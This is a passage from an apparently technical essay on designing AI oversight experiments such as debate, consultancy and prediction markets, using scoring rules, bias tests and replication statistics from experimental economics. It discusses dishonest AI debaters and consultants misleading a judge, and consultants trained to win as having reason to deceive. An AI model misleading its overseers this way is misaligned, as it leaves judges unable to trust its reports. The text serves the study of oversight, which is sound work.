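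Carro and colleagues also found that speaking second gave a clear advantage in five of six model pairings. Each debater should therefore argue both sides of a question, and speak first in some debates and second in others.

### Why an honest probability pays best

The judge's goal is to report an accurate probability. A scoring rule turns the report and the true answer into a score, and the rule is proper if people expect to do best by reporting what they believe.

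An obvious but improper rule pays the judge $10 times the probability given to the true answer. The table compares it with two proper rules for a judge who believes A has a 0.70 probability of being right. The quadratic rule pays $10 × (1 − error²), where the error is the difference between the probability the judge reports for A and the outcome (1 if A is right, 0 if A is wrong).

| Reported probability of A | Expected pay, improper rule | Expected pay, quadratic rule | Expected log loss |
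|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $5.00 | $7.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | $5.40 | $7.80 | 0.632 |
| 0.70 | $5.80 | $7.90 | 0.611 |
| 0.80 | $6.20 | $7.80 | 0.639 |
| 0.90 | $6.60 | $7.50 | 0.765 |
| 1.00 | $7.00 | $7.00 | Infinite |

Under the improper rule, the judge should claim to be certain. The other two rules favour 0.70. For any belief *p* and report *q*, the expected squared error is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

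The judge controls only the last term, which is zero when the report equals the belief. The logarithmic rule, which also underlies the market scoring rule, is awkward for paying people because its penalty can be infinite.

The quadratic rule has a different weakness. Suppose a judge believes there is a 0.70 probability that A is right. Reporting 0.70 earns the judge $9.10 if A is right and $5.10 if not, while reporting 0.50 earns $7.50 either way. The honest report earns 40 cents more on average, but a cautious judge might prefer the certain $7.50.

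The binarized rule, which Hossain and Okui introduced in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013), deals with this by paying the judge in chances of winning a fixed prize. A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the judge wins the prize if the squared error is smaller than that number. Only two payments are possible, so a judge who wants the best chance of the larger one should report honestly, however much they dislike risk.

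### When explaining the payment makes reports worse

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people actually respond to the binarized rule this way. They told students the probability that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, then simply asked them for that probability. The prize was $8. If the probability of red was 80%, these were some of the options:

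| Report | Chance of prize if red | Chance of prize if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, worth 8 cents, but greatly raises the chance if the urn is blue.

All participants were told that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning. Participants who also saw the chance of winning for each possible report made false reports 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who saw no figures. The difference came from cases where the true probability was not 50%. In those cases, the rate of false reports was 52.8% with the figures and 20.3% without them, and most of the false reports made with the figures lay between the true probability and 50%. Another group started without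 the figures but learned their chances of winning after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning removed the bias towards 50%, but 32.5% of reports were still false. Participants' sense of understanding was a poor guide to their accuracy. Of those who saw the figures, 80% said they understood how their pay worked, compared with 72% of those who did not see them, but the second group reported more accurately.

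The bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition. Without the figures, they reproduced the original findings that men were more overconfident than women and that this helped explain why more men chose to compete. With the figures, they found neither result. In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa confirmed the bias towards the centre by reanalysing Danz and colleagues' data, without running the experiment again.

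In an oversight experiment, this bias could look like a failure to use the evidence. A judge who works out the correct 0.927 after a debate but reports 0.80 to be safe would seem to have underrated the winning side. Experimenters can detect the bias by starting with a few rounds in which judges only repeat a probability they are given. They can also tell judges that accuracy gives them the best chance of the prize and offer the formula on request. Only one of the 60 participants in the version without figures asked for it.

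In online studies, it may be enough to ask participants what they believe without paying them for accuracy. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which complex payment rules, despite their theoretical advantages, did not always produce better data.

### Getting a probability from a language model

A scoring rule only measures an AI judge's accuracy unless the experimenter also trains the judge on the score. The experimenter can get a probability from the judge in three ways.

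One way to record the judge's beliefs is to ask for a probability. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's stated probabilities were overconfident. The model also sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Fine-tuning it on human judges' verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies improved its accuracy and calibration.

They got their best-calibrated results by reading the probabilities that the fine-tuned model assigned to each debater's name as the next word. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" 0.20, with the rest going to other words, the judge's probability for A is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. This works less well for a model that reasons first, because its reasoning has usually settled on a winner before it gives the name.

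The third way is to ask for a verdict several times and count the votes. The 2026 training experiments sampled the judge eight times and used the share of votes as the reward. This reduces noise, but the vote share can differ from the judge's degree of belief. A judge that correctly calculates a 70% probability for A every time will vote for A all eight times and appear certain. To compare the judge's beliefs with an ideal posterior, it is better to let the model reason, ask it for a probability and average over several runs.

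The two answers' probabilities should also add up to 100%, so it is safer to ask for both in the same conversation. Filbry and colleagues asked models for related probabilities about future events. When each question came in a separate conversation, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half the cases for almost every model and rule they tested. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

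Testing calibration with an ordinary answer key takes many rounds. If a judge reports 80% confidence in 100 rounds, the share of correct verdicts still has a standard error of four percentage points from chance alone. In a designed test, the researcher can instead compare each report with the known posterior. This works best in rounds where there are no debaters and the judge sees all the signals, so that nobody's selection of evidence affects the result.

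If the judge consistently reports 90% in these rounds when the evidence supports 75%, its log-odds are twice as large as they should be. Halving them turns 90% into 75%, and 99% into about 91%. The researcher can apply the same correction to the debate rounds and publish the scores both with and without it. Fitting the correction to the debate rounds would be a mistake, because it could also hide errors that the debaters caused.

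## Separating information never sent from information misread

A judge can miss the ideal posterior because some of the evidence never reached the transcript, or because the judge misread the evidence that did. In a designed test, the experimenter can tell the two apart by comparing the judge with the ideal reader. In log loss, the two parts add up to the whole shortfall:

- **Never sent:** the ideal reader's loss minus the loss of someone who holds every signal
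- **Misread:** the judge's loss minus the ideal reader's loss

### Splitting the shortfall in the five-signal example

In the example with five signals, of which each side may show two, someone who holds all five has a log loss of 0.384. A naive judge scores 0.501 after a debate and 0.802 after a consultancy. The shortfalls divide as follows, with small differences due to rounding:

| Protocol | Total shortfall | Never sent | Misread |
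|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.117 | 0.036 | 0.081 |
| Consultancy | 0.419 | 0.129 | 0.289 |

Misreading makes up about 69% of the shortfall in both protocols, but they need different repairs.

In debate, the two losses never occur in the same round. The protocol loses information only when the signals split three to two, and the naive judge then correctly reports 0.50. All the misreading happens in the other 56% of rounds, where one side runs out of signals and the judge fails to infer what that implies. The best repair for debate is to change the rules so that each debater can show three signals. This removes the protocol's loss completely and cuts the misreading from 0.081 to 0.018, since the judge has less to infer.

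The same change makes consultancy worse. With a limit of three, the loss from unsent signals falls from 0.129 to 0.030, but the loss from misreading rises from 0.289 to 0.411. The judge needs help first, and a closer look at the misreading shows what kind. If the ideal reader's posterior for A is *r* and the judge reports *q*, the judge's expected extra loss is

*r* ln(*r*/*q*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*))

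When a consultant for A shows two signals, *r* is 0.673 and *q* is 0.845, so the judge loses 0.09. When the consultant shows one, *r* is 0.073 and *q* is 0.70, and the loss is 0.88. The consultant shows fewer than two signals in 28% of rounds, and these rounds account for 77% of the misreading.

The experimenter should therefore teach the judge that a consultant who can find only one favourable signal is defending the wrong answer 93% of the time. If the judge interpreted one signal and silence correctly but still took two signals at face value, the misreading would fall from 0.289 to 0.066.

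This formula doesn't use the true answer, but it is worth scoring judges against that answer too. If judges beat the ideal reader over many rounds, the calculated benchmark must be wrong.

### Information sent and information received

Experimental economists have made the same split with human participants. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) studies a game between a sender and a receiver. A computer draws a ball from an urn containing one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red.

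The sender first chooses a plan, which gives the probability of each message ("red", "blue" or an empty message) for each colour of ball. The receiver sees this plan. The sender then learns the ball's colour and can secretly change the probabilities for that colour. A random draw decides whether the message comes from the original or the revised plan. The receiver sees the message and guesses the colour.

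The six treatments combined two message rules with three levels of commitment. Under the unverifiable rule, the sender could send any message. Under the verifiable rule, the sender could not misstate whether the ball was red or blue, but could always send the empty message. The level of commitment was the probability that the original plan applied, which was 20%, 80% or 100%. Each of the 384 students played 25 rounds of one treatment with changing partners, and the analysis covers the last ten.

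When the plan rarely applies, theory makes the familiar predictions of full disclosure with verifiable messages and no information with cheap talk.

In theory, the message rule makes no difference when the plan always applies. In 300 rounds with 100 red balls and 200 blue ones, the sender's best plan under the unverifiable rule is to say "red" for every red ball and for half the blue ones. The receiver then hears "red" 200 times, and the ball is red in 100 of those rounds, so guessing red is no worse than guessing blue. If the receiver guesses red every time they hear "red", the sender wins 200 rounds instead of the 100 they would win by being honest. Under the verifiable rule, the sender can get the same result by sending the empty message for every red ball and half the blue ones.

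Fréchette and colleagues measured information with two correlations. Information received is the correlation between the ball's colour and the receiver's actual guess. Information sent is the correlation between the colour and the guess a perfect Bayesian would make, given how senders behaved. Both equal 1 if the guesses are always right and 0 if they are unrelated to the colour. The table gives information received for the treatments in which the plan usually or always applied.

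| Messages | Chance that the plan applies | Predicted | Sent | Received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | 20% | 1.00 | 0.90 | – |
| Verifiable | 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Verifiable | 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Unverifiable | 20% | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| Unverifiable | 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Unverifiable | 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

As the theory predicted, more commitment reduced the information sent under the verifiable rule and increased it under the unverifiable one. The theory also predicted that the two rules would be equivalent with full commitment, but the information senders conveyed measured 0.77 under the verifiable rule and 0.34 under the unverifiable one.

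Correlations do not add up as log losses do, but they still allow a rough split between information never sent and information misread. With unverifiable messages and full commitment, teaching receivers to reason perfectly could have raised the information received from 0.22 to at most 0.34, assuming senders behaved the same way. Making the messages verifiable raised it to 0.68, even though receivers still made mistakes. An experimenter who finds this pattern in an oversight protocol should make the evidence checkable before training the judge.

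### Why verifiable messages carried more

Receivers' mistakes explain only part of the gap. The measure of information sent already excludes those mistakes, but senders might have adapted to the receivers they faced. Fréchette and colleagues calculated that if senders had responded as well as possible to the actual receivers, information sent would have been 0.75 with verifiable messages and 0.60 with unverifiable ones. That difference of 0.15 is about a third of the observed gap. Such senders would also have conveyed more with unverifiable messages than theory predicted, whereas the actual senders conveyed less.

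The researchers attribute most of the gap to what they call commitment blindness, in which some senders chose their plan as if they could still change it later. With unverifiable messages, this means always saying "red". In the 80% treatment, 30% of the observed strategies did this, and they conveyed almost no information (0.01). With verifiable messages, the same mistake means proving every red ball and leaving the blue ones unmentioned. These strategies made up 33% of the total and conveyed almost everything (0.94). The mistake therefore reduced information when messages were unverifiable and increased it when they were verifiable. A dislike of lying would not produce this pattern, because it would make unverifiable messages more informative.

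The experiment does not show why senders made this mistake. They may have misunderstood commitment or expected receivers to respond differently, and choosing a plan for both colours is also harder than choosing one message. AI debaters that can calculate the best plan might avoid this mistake, and the advantage of verifiable messages would then shrink under full commitment. But most AI debaters have no binding public plan, and without one, verifiable messages convey more in both theory and experiment.

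Farina and colleagues used the same two-part method in their urn experiment and found that senders can also convey more than their incentives suggest. When senders chose three balls from 50, theory predicted that the information sent would be 0.22, but it was 0.39. Some of the difference came from the 17% of senders who avoided misleading the receiver. These senders earned about 51 points per round, compared with 65 for those who played close to the self-interested strategy. An AI consultant trained to win would have a reason to mislead the receiver, so the experimenter should also calculate how much information goes unsent under fully self-interested strategies.

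### How much private information reaches a price

Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, developed a method to estimate how much of traders' information is reflected in market prices. They applied it to a large number of experimental markets in which they knew exactly what information each trader held. Prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the private information.

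For example, suppose a share pays £1 if the answer is Yes, and its price is 50p. The traders' private clues together justify a price of 80p, a rise of 30p. If the price rises only to 64p, it has made 14p of that rise, or 47%. A supervisor who used this price as a verdict would see a weak case for Yes, although the traders' combined clues made a fairly strong one.

This estimate covers the whole shortfall, so it doesn't show whether traders failed to reveal their clues through their offers or other traders failed to interpret those offers. An experimenter can separate the two by calculating what an ideal reader would conclude from the full record of trades. In the hardest of Galanis's markets, for example, the last trader can work out the answer from two opening prices of 0.5 if the first two traders reasoned correctly. If they did and the last trader still leaves the price at 0.5, the information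 was in the record and the last trader misread it. If the first trader guessed a price, the record never contained the information, and replacing the last trader would not help.

Public information can also get too much weight. Ruiz-Buforn, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues (2020), in *Overweighting of public information in financial markets*, released a public signal in a laboratory market. Traders' demand for other information fell and prices became less informative, mainly because traders gave the public signal too much weight. The same could happen in amplification if every helper reads the same weak summary. A test could add a shared signal of low reliability and check whether the verdict moves further from the ideal posterior, even though total evidence has increased.

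Bond (2025), in *How well do financial prices aggregate dispersed information?*, is similarly pessimistic about real financial markets, estimating that a single representative investor's information is much more informative than the price. Nobody can observe what real investors know, so this estimate has to rely on a formula derived from market clearing and is less direct than the laboratory evidence.

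### What the agent gains by telling the truth

A developer who plans to train an AI system on a judge's verdicts needs to know whether the system would earn more by being honest. The measure that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use for this, which appeared in the worked example, is called the agent score difference:

Agent score difference = ln(*p*<sub>true</sub>) − ln(*p*<sub>false</sub>)

Each *p* is the probability the judge gives to an answer after the agent has argued for it. The two come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If the judge gives 0.8 to the honest agent's answer and 0.6 to the dishonest agent's, the difference is ln(0.8) − ln(0.6), or about 0.29.

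A judge can be accurate even when the protocol gives the agent no such incentive. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the agent picks an answer and the judge always believes it. In their trial on school mathematics questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would have been over 90% accurate. But the judge gives the agent's answer a probability of 1 whether it is true or false, so the agent score difference is zero. Training on these verdicts would give the model no incentive to stay honest.

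The five-signal example contains a milder case. A naive judge is right 54.1% of the time when the consultant's side is assigned at random, and 83.7% when the consultant chooses the side that most signals favour. The agent score difference is 0.15 in both cases, because it compares what the consultant would score on each side, regardless of how often it picks each. The measure can also separate the protocol's effect from the judge's. A judge who saw all five signals would produce a difference of 1.69. An ideal reader of the transcript would produce 1.55 in debate and 1.38 in consultancy, while a naive judge produces only 0.56 and 0.15.

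Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as agents, some of which had a calculator. They used a version based on the Brier score, which equals twice the gap between *p*<sub>true</sub> and *p*<sub>false</sub>. The score was 1.37 to 1.42 for the four forms of debate, 1.24 for the judge alone, 1.23 for a judge who read a single argument, and 0.28 to 0.37 for the four forms of consultancy. Judges who could question a consultant were therefore worse at distinguishing honest agents from dishonest ones than judges who answered alone.

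The researchers suspect that the conversation itself makes the judge easier to manipulate, but the consultants also had a different prompt from the agents who made a single argument, which may have contributed. Debate's advantage over the unaided judge was small, and the experiment used only one judge model.

The agent score difference should not replace log loss, because it rewards overconfidence. In a debate where both sides speak at once, it is the judge's log-odds for the true answer. Doubling all of the ideal reader's log-odds in the example would raise its agent score difference from 1.55 to 3.09 but worsen its log loss from 0.420 to 0.473. The measure also assumes that models can argue for a false answer as well as a determined liar would. Because an average can hide rare questions on which lying is the better strategy, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend looking at the worst cases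 too.

### Known errors in weighing evidence

A judge who sees all the signals can still misread them. Daniel Benjamin's 2019 review, *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, covers decades of experiments on how people update their beliefs. People usually infer too little from evidence, especially when it is plentiful or very reliable, though they sometimes infer too much from weak evidence. They also give too little weight to the prior (base-rate neglect).

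Economists often measure these two errors with one equation:

ln(reported odds) = *d* × ln(prior odds) + *c* × ln(likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one answer is right than if the other is. For a "red" card with 70% reliability, it is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. Bayes' rule requires both *c* and *d* to be 1. If *c* is below 1, the judge infers too little from the evidence, and if *d* is below 1, the judge neglects the prior.

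Suppose red and blue are equally likely, and a judge who sees a "red" card reports a 60% chance of red when the correct answer is 70%. The prior odds are 1 to 1, so their logarithm is zero and the report depends only on *c*. Dividing the log odds of 60% by the log odds of 70% gives *c* = 0.41/0.85, or 0.48. In another round, only one box in five is red, and the judge reports 43% after seeing a "red" card. With *c* already known, this report gives *d* = 0.50.

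The correct answer in the second round is 37%, so the judge is only six points off, although it gives both the card and the prior about half the weight they deserve. The two errors nearly cancel. An experimenter who used only that prior might conclude that the judge updates well. The prior and the evidence therefore have to vary separately, in rounds where the judge sees all the signals and no debater is involved. The table lists tests of this kind, each with cards of 70% reliability:

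| Error | Test | Correct probability of red | Sign of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little inference | Even prior, one red card | 70% | A report between 50% and 70% |
| Base-rate neglect | 20% prior, one red card | 37% | A report closer to 70% |
| Judging by proportions | Even prior, two red cards and one blue; then five red and four blue | 70% both times | Less confidence the second time |
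| Favouring the current belief | Even prior, two red cards, then a third that is red or blue | 93% or 70% | The blue card moves the log-odds less than the red one |

The proportions test matters for long transcripts because a judge who goes by proportions will lose confidence as a debate gets longer, even if the balance of evidence stays the same. One surplus red card is equally strong evidence among three cards or nine, but five out of nine looks like a weaker majority than two out of three. To test for correlation neglect, the experimenter can add rounds in which two reports rest on the same card.

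Without such rounds, an error in weighing evidence can look like good judgement about a consultant. Take the judge whose *c* is 0.48, and suppose it naively accepts whatever the consultant shows. After two signals for A, it reports 69%, very close to the ideal reader's 67%, but only because it gives both signals too little weight, not because it allows for the consultant's selection. When the consultant shows one signal, this judge reports 60%, while the ideal reader reports 7%.

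Farina and colleagues could separate these errors because their experiment included both selected and unselected evidence. Receivers did fairly well with unselected evidence and made larger mistakes when the sender had selected or partly hidden the evidence. For messages of the same average quality, receivers guessed 17 points lower when the sender had picked one ball from 50 than when the sender had only one. The best response to the actual senders would have been to guess 26 points lower. When senders could show three balls, receivers guessed 28 points lower, and the best response would have been 43 points lower. In both cases, receivers made about two-thirds of the necessary adjustment.

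Receivers can also miss what disclosing one attribute implies about another. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes an experiment in which senders could reveal one or two attributes of the same thing. With two attributes, senders disclosed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to grow suspicious about the second if they revealed only the first. Receivers did not become more suspicious. A designed test can check for this by giving a consultant two kinds of signal, such as cards and marks. The test compares the judge's belief about the marks when the consultant shows only cards with its belief when the consultant shows nothing.

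## Choosing the sample size, and what replications have shown

In the five-signal debate, misread evidence raises a naive judge's log loss by 0.08. Chance could easily hide a difference of that size or produce one where none exists. The number of rounds an experiment needs depends largely on how many are independent.

### What counts as one observation

Twelve traders in one market all see the same prices. If an early price misleads all twelve, the researcher has observed one failure, not twelve. *Session Effects in the Laboratory* (Fréchette, 2006) describes two ways results from one session can be linked. A static effect comes from something the whole session shares, such as a question one participant asks while the experimenter reads the instructions aloud. A dynamic effect develops as participants watch and imitate each other.

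Experimental economists often deal with this by treating each session's average as a single observation. If 15 people play ten rounds, their 150 decisions become one number. Fréchette points out that averaging hides how much the participants varied, and that it wastes data when there is no session effect.

Repeated runs of one AI model create the same problem. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls it pseudoreplication to treat a model's responses as if they came from independent participants. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how misbehaviour arises in language models, counting every response separately would have inflated one effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

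The usual remedy is a clustered standard error. A standard error measures how far an average is likely to be from its true value by chance, and the clustered version accounts for similarity among results in the same group. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated an ordinary standard error of 0.44 points and a clustered one of 1.34 for a reading test with several questions about each passage.

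Suppose a researcher draws 20 sets of signals and runs 50 debates on each, and the judge is right in 75% of the 1,000 debates. If the correlation between two verdicts on the same signals is 0.2, those debates carry as much information as

1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) = 93 independent debates

The standard error of the 75% is then 4.5 percentage points, not the 1.4 that an ordinary calculation would give. Running more debates on the same signals barely helps:

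| Sets of signals | Debates on each | Total debates | Equivalent independent debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 93 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 96 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 185 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 556 |

The right grouping depends on the claim. Grouping by set of signals is enough for a claim about how one model would judge new draws. A claim about AI judges in general needs many models. When there are only a few, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends presenting the results as a description of those models alone.

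Galanis ran 1,772 markets in the first wave, but they came from only 12 teams of AI traders, so the main analysis clusters the standard errors by team. Without that clustering, three more effects became statistically significant: playing six rounds instead of three, telling traders about earlier results, and moving from the easy to the medium structure. Galanis takes this as a sign that the estimates depend on the assumed correlation, and does not count the three effects as findings.

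Calculating standard errors with larger groups is sometimes the less cautious choice. *Clustering Standard Errors at the "Session" Level* argues that the experimental design should determine the grouping. When each person makes many decisions, grouping by session can give a smaller standard error than grouping by person, which can produce false positives. Researchers should choose the grouping before they see the results.

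### How many rounds to run

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. For 90% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent rounds needed is roughly

10.5 × variance / difference²

where 10.5 is the square of 3.242, the sum of 1.960 for the significance level and 1.282 for the power. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of rounds.

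Suppose the naive judge and the ideal reader of the five-signal debate read the same transcripts. Their accuracy is identical, so comparing accuracy would not separate them over any number of rounds. Their log losses, however, differ by 0.081 on average. If the researcher scores both against the true answer, this difference has a variance of 0.096 from round to round, and the test needs about 150 rounds to detect it.

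Much of that variance is luck, which the researcher can remove by scoring both judges against the ideal reader's posterior instead. The average difference is still 0.081, but the variance falls to 0.005, so about nine rounds are enough. Real judges are less consistent than these two imaginary ones, so an actual experiment would need more rounds, but scoring this way can still greatly reduce the number needed.

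Using the same signals for both protocols also makes the comparison more precise. If the scores under debate and consultancy have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them draw by draw halves the variance of the difference. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, runs clustered and paired comparisons of this kind.

### When a few verdicts decide the average

Capping log loss stops one confident mistake from making the average infinite, but the result then depends on the cap. Suppose a judge gives the truth a probability of 90% in 99 rounds and almost zero in the hundredth:

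| Lowest probability that the scoring allows | Loss in the bad round | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| One in a million billion | 34.5 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

A second judge who always assigns 75% probability to the true answer has an average loss of 0.29, which is worse than the first judge's under one cap and better under the other.

Galanis used the second cap, which is why the mean loss in the AI markets was so far above the median. In the very hard structure, over 19% of markets had a loss above 20. These large losses made the means so noisy that the test could not distinguish the medium structure from the hard one (p = 0.45), or the hard from the very hard (p = 0.76). The medians differed significantly in both comparisons (p = 0.007 and p = 0.002), but those tests did not cluster by team, so their p-values are probably too low.

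The median alone would mislead in the other direction, because a judge who is confidently wrong one time in ten can still have an excellent median, and those wrong verdicts matter most for safety. A report should therefore give the median, the mean with its cap, and the share of rounds in which the judge gave the true answer a probability below, say, 10%. In a designed test, that share should appear beside the ideal reader's, since the ideal reader will also sometimes be confidently wrong because the signals are misleading.

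### Repeating the Plott and Sunder markets

Plott and Sunder's evidence for full pooling came from only five markets, in series B (a security for each state, with different payments to different traders) and series C (one security worth the same to everyone). Full pooling predicted prices better than each rival model, with a p-value of 0.031, the smallest their test could give with five markets. If two models are equally good, the chance that a given one predicts better in all five markets is 1/32, or 0.031.

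Corgnet and colleagues set out to repeat these markets with enough data to detect the original effect 90% of the time. They calculated how many times larger the new sample had to be from

(3.242 / *z*)²

where *z* expresses the strength of the original result in standard errors. For prices and profits, *z* was 1.866, which gives a multiple of 3.0. For the question of who ended up holding the securities, the result was weaker and the multiple was 3.8. They rounded up to four and ran each of the five markets four times, with 144 students in all.

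The replication was preregistered and closely followed the original procedures, including the sequence of states and the traders' previous experience. The person who ran the auctions did not know the full-pooling price.

The full-pooling model no longer predicted prices best. Its predictions were further from actual prices, on average, than those of the model in which traders use only their own information (p = 0.048). It still predicted profits better than both other models in series C, and final holdings better than the own-information model in series B. Using experienced traders did not bring prices closer to full pooling. Corgnet and colleagues suggest that differences between the two groups of students may explain part of the discrepancy, since markets with more reflective traders tend to pool information better.

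### From 50% to 95% to 0.2%

Corgnet and colleagues also calculated the post-study probability, which is how much a reader should believe the original claim after each study. This is another use of Bayes' rule, where the evidence is whether the study found a significant result. The reliability of that evidence depends on the study's power and false positive rate.

Take a reader who began at 50%, and imagine 10,000 claims like this one, of which half are true. Corgnet and colleagues put the original study's power to distinguish full pooling from the own-information model at 94.57%, so it would confirm 4,729 of the 5,000 true claims. At a 5% false-positive rate, it would also confirm 250 of the false ones. The probability that a confirmed claim is true is

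4,729 / (4,729 + 250) = 95%

Now repeat the study for all the confirmed claims. With a power of 99.99%, the replication would miss only about 0.5 of the 4,729 true claims. It would correctly find nothing for 95% of the 250 false ones, or 237.5. Among the claims that fail to replicate, the share that are true is

0.5 / (0.5 + 237.5) = 0.2%

Even a reader who began at 99% would end at about 16%.

The drop to 0.2% depends heavily on the replication's power. Corgnet and colleagues assume that the true effect is as large as the original result implied, and they use the *z*-score itself as the size of the effect. A *z*-score grows with the number of sessions, so this probably overstates the effect in each one. By the rule they used to choose the sample, four times the original data would give a power of about 96% for prices. A reader who stood at 95% after the original study would then end up much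 less certain that the claim was false:

| Power of the replication | Probability of the claim after it fails |
|---|---|
| 90% | 67% |
| 96% | 43% |
| 99% | 17% |
| 99.99% | 0.2% |

These figures reflect only the lack of a significant result. Prices were closer to the own-information model, which is further evidence against full pooling. The replication is therefore a good reason to doubt the original finding, but 0.2% is too precise a measure of that doubt.

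### A design in which full pooling worked

Corgnet and colleagues then combined the two features that Plott and Sunder had tested separately. Their series D had a security for each state, and each security paid the same to everyone. They ran eight sessions with new participants, and full pooling predicted prices most closely in all eight.

The full-pooling model still fit unevenly. Its average error ranged from 0.4 francs in one session to 108 in another, where the own-information model was off by 127. It was not clearly better than the own-information model on a second measure of fit, or than the worst-case model on a third.

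Both features make an offer easier to interpret, as Plott and Sunder suspected. A market used for oversight should probably have both, with a share for each possible answer and the same payment to every agent that holds the winning share.

Choo, Kaplan and Zultan also used a security for each state but divided the information differently, and their prices revealed the true state only after traders had gained experience. Corgnet and colleagues ask for independent replication of their own result, because Plott and Sunder's data had once looked just as convincing. The published version of their paper, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2022), calls the pooling of information in asset markets "fragile".

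### Eighteen other laboratory experiments

This failure was not unusual. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments that two leading journals published between 2011 and 2014. They posted their plans in advance and chose samples with at least 90% power to detect the original effects. Eleven of the 18 replications (61%) found a significant effect in the original direction. If all the original effects had been real and accurately measured, about 92% should have replicated.

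The replicated effects were on average 66% as large as the original ones, and four were close to zero. Journals are more likely to publish striking results, so the published effects may have been too large. A replication with 90% power to detect the published effect has only about 57% power to detect one 66% as large. Restoring the power to 90% takes about 2.3 times as many observations, and anyone who plans an oversight experiment around a published effect should allow for this.

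Studies with stronger original evidence replicated more often. Of the eight with a p-value below 0.01, only one failed to replicate, compared with six of the other ten. Plott and Sunder's result (p = 0.031) would have fallen in the second group. So would Michael and colleagues' finding that human debate had an advantage over consultancy (p = 0.04), although Khan and colleagues later found a similar advantage with AI debaters. Eighteen studies are too few to establish a rule, but a single result of that strength needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

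By the same measure, an earlier project had replicated only 36% of 100 psychology studies. Camerer and colleagues suggest that economics may have done better because its experimenters pay participants according to their choices, avoid deceiving them and publish their instructions. Oversight researchers can easily adopt the last practice by publishing every prompt, model version and setting.

### What this means for oversight tests

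An oversight experiment should include several signal structures. Traders in series B, C and D all got the same kind of clues, but changing what the securities paid changed the result. Similarly, a protocol that works with five independent signals may fail when two of them overlap. If each structure counts as one observation, a simple one-sided test needs at least five structures to reach significance, and with five the protocol has to beat its rival in all of them. The p-value is then 0.031, which for the same reason was the lowest Plott and Sunder could get.

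The researcher should also register the analysis before running it. In the replication, full pooling did worse than the own-information model by average error, but better by the share of price changes that moved towards its prediction. Someone who chose the measure afterwards could have reported either result. The registered plan should state the main measure and its cap, how standard errors will be grouped, and how unreadable replies will be treated. It should specify what a naive judge and an ideal reader would each do, so that nobody can adjust the benchmarks to fit the data.

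Repeating the experiment with other models shows whether the result depends on one model's quirks. Models from different developers are more informative than several versions of the same model, which may share the same faults. Since new models appear every few months, the code should make it easy to rerun the whole experiment.

Finally, researchers should set aside some structures and not use them until the prompts and rules are final. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions of the judge's instructions, each on fresh draws with the standard error of 4.5 points from the earlier example. Even if all 20 are equally good, the highest-scoring one will appear about 8 points better than average by luck, and that advantage will disappear on the reserved structures.

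The reserved structures should differ from the others in more than their numbers. If the researcher developed the instructions on independent signals held by both debaters, the reserved set could include overlapping signals, or signals that only one debater holds. The set also has to stay unpublished so that later models are not trained on it. Once the researcher has used its results to revise the instructions, the set is no longer a fair test, and the next version needs a new one.

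## How well laboratory results have predicted behaviour outside

External validity is the extent to which an experimental result holds outside the experiment. A result can lack it even if it replicates in every laboratory. Economists have argued about external validity at length because most of their experiments put students in an invented situation for an hour or two and pay them modest sums.

### The dispute over generalisability

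Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argue that being in a laboratory changes how people behave. In their model, people choose the action with the highest total of

*M* + *W*

where *W* is the value of the money they earn and *M* is the moral satisfaction or discomfort of the choice. Being watched makes a selfish choice more uncomfortable, and higher stakes make the money matter more. An experimenter who records every choice and pays a few dollars should therefore see more kindness than the same people show elsewhere. Behaviour also depends on the context of the decision and on who volunteers.

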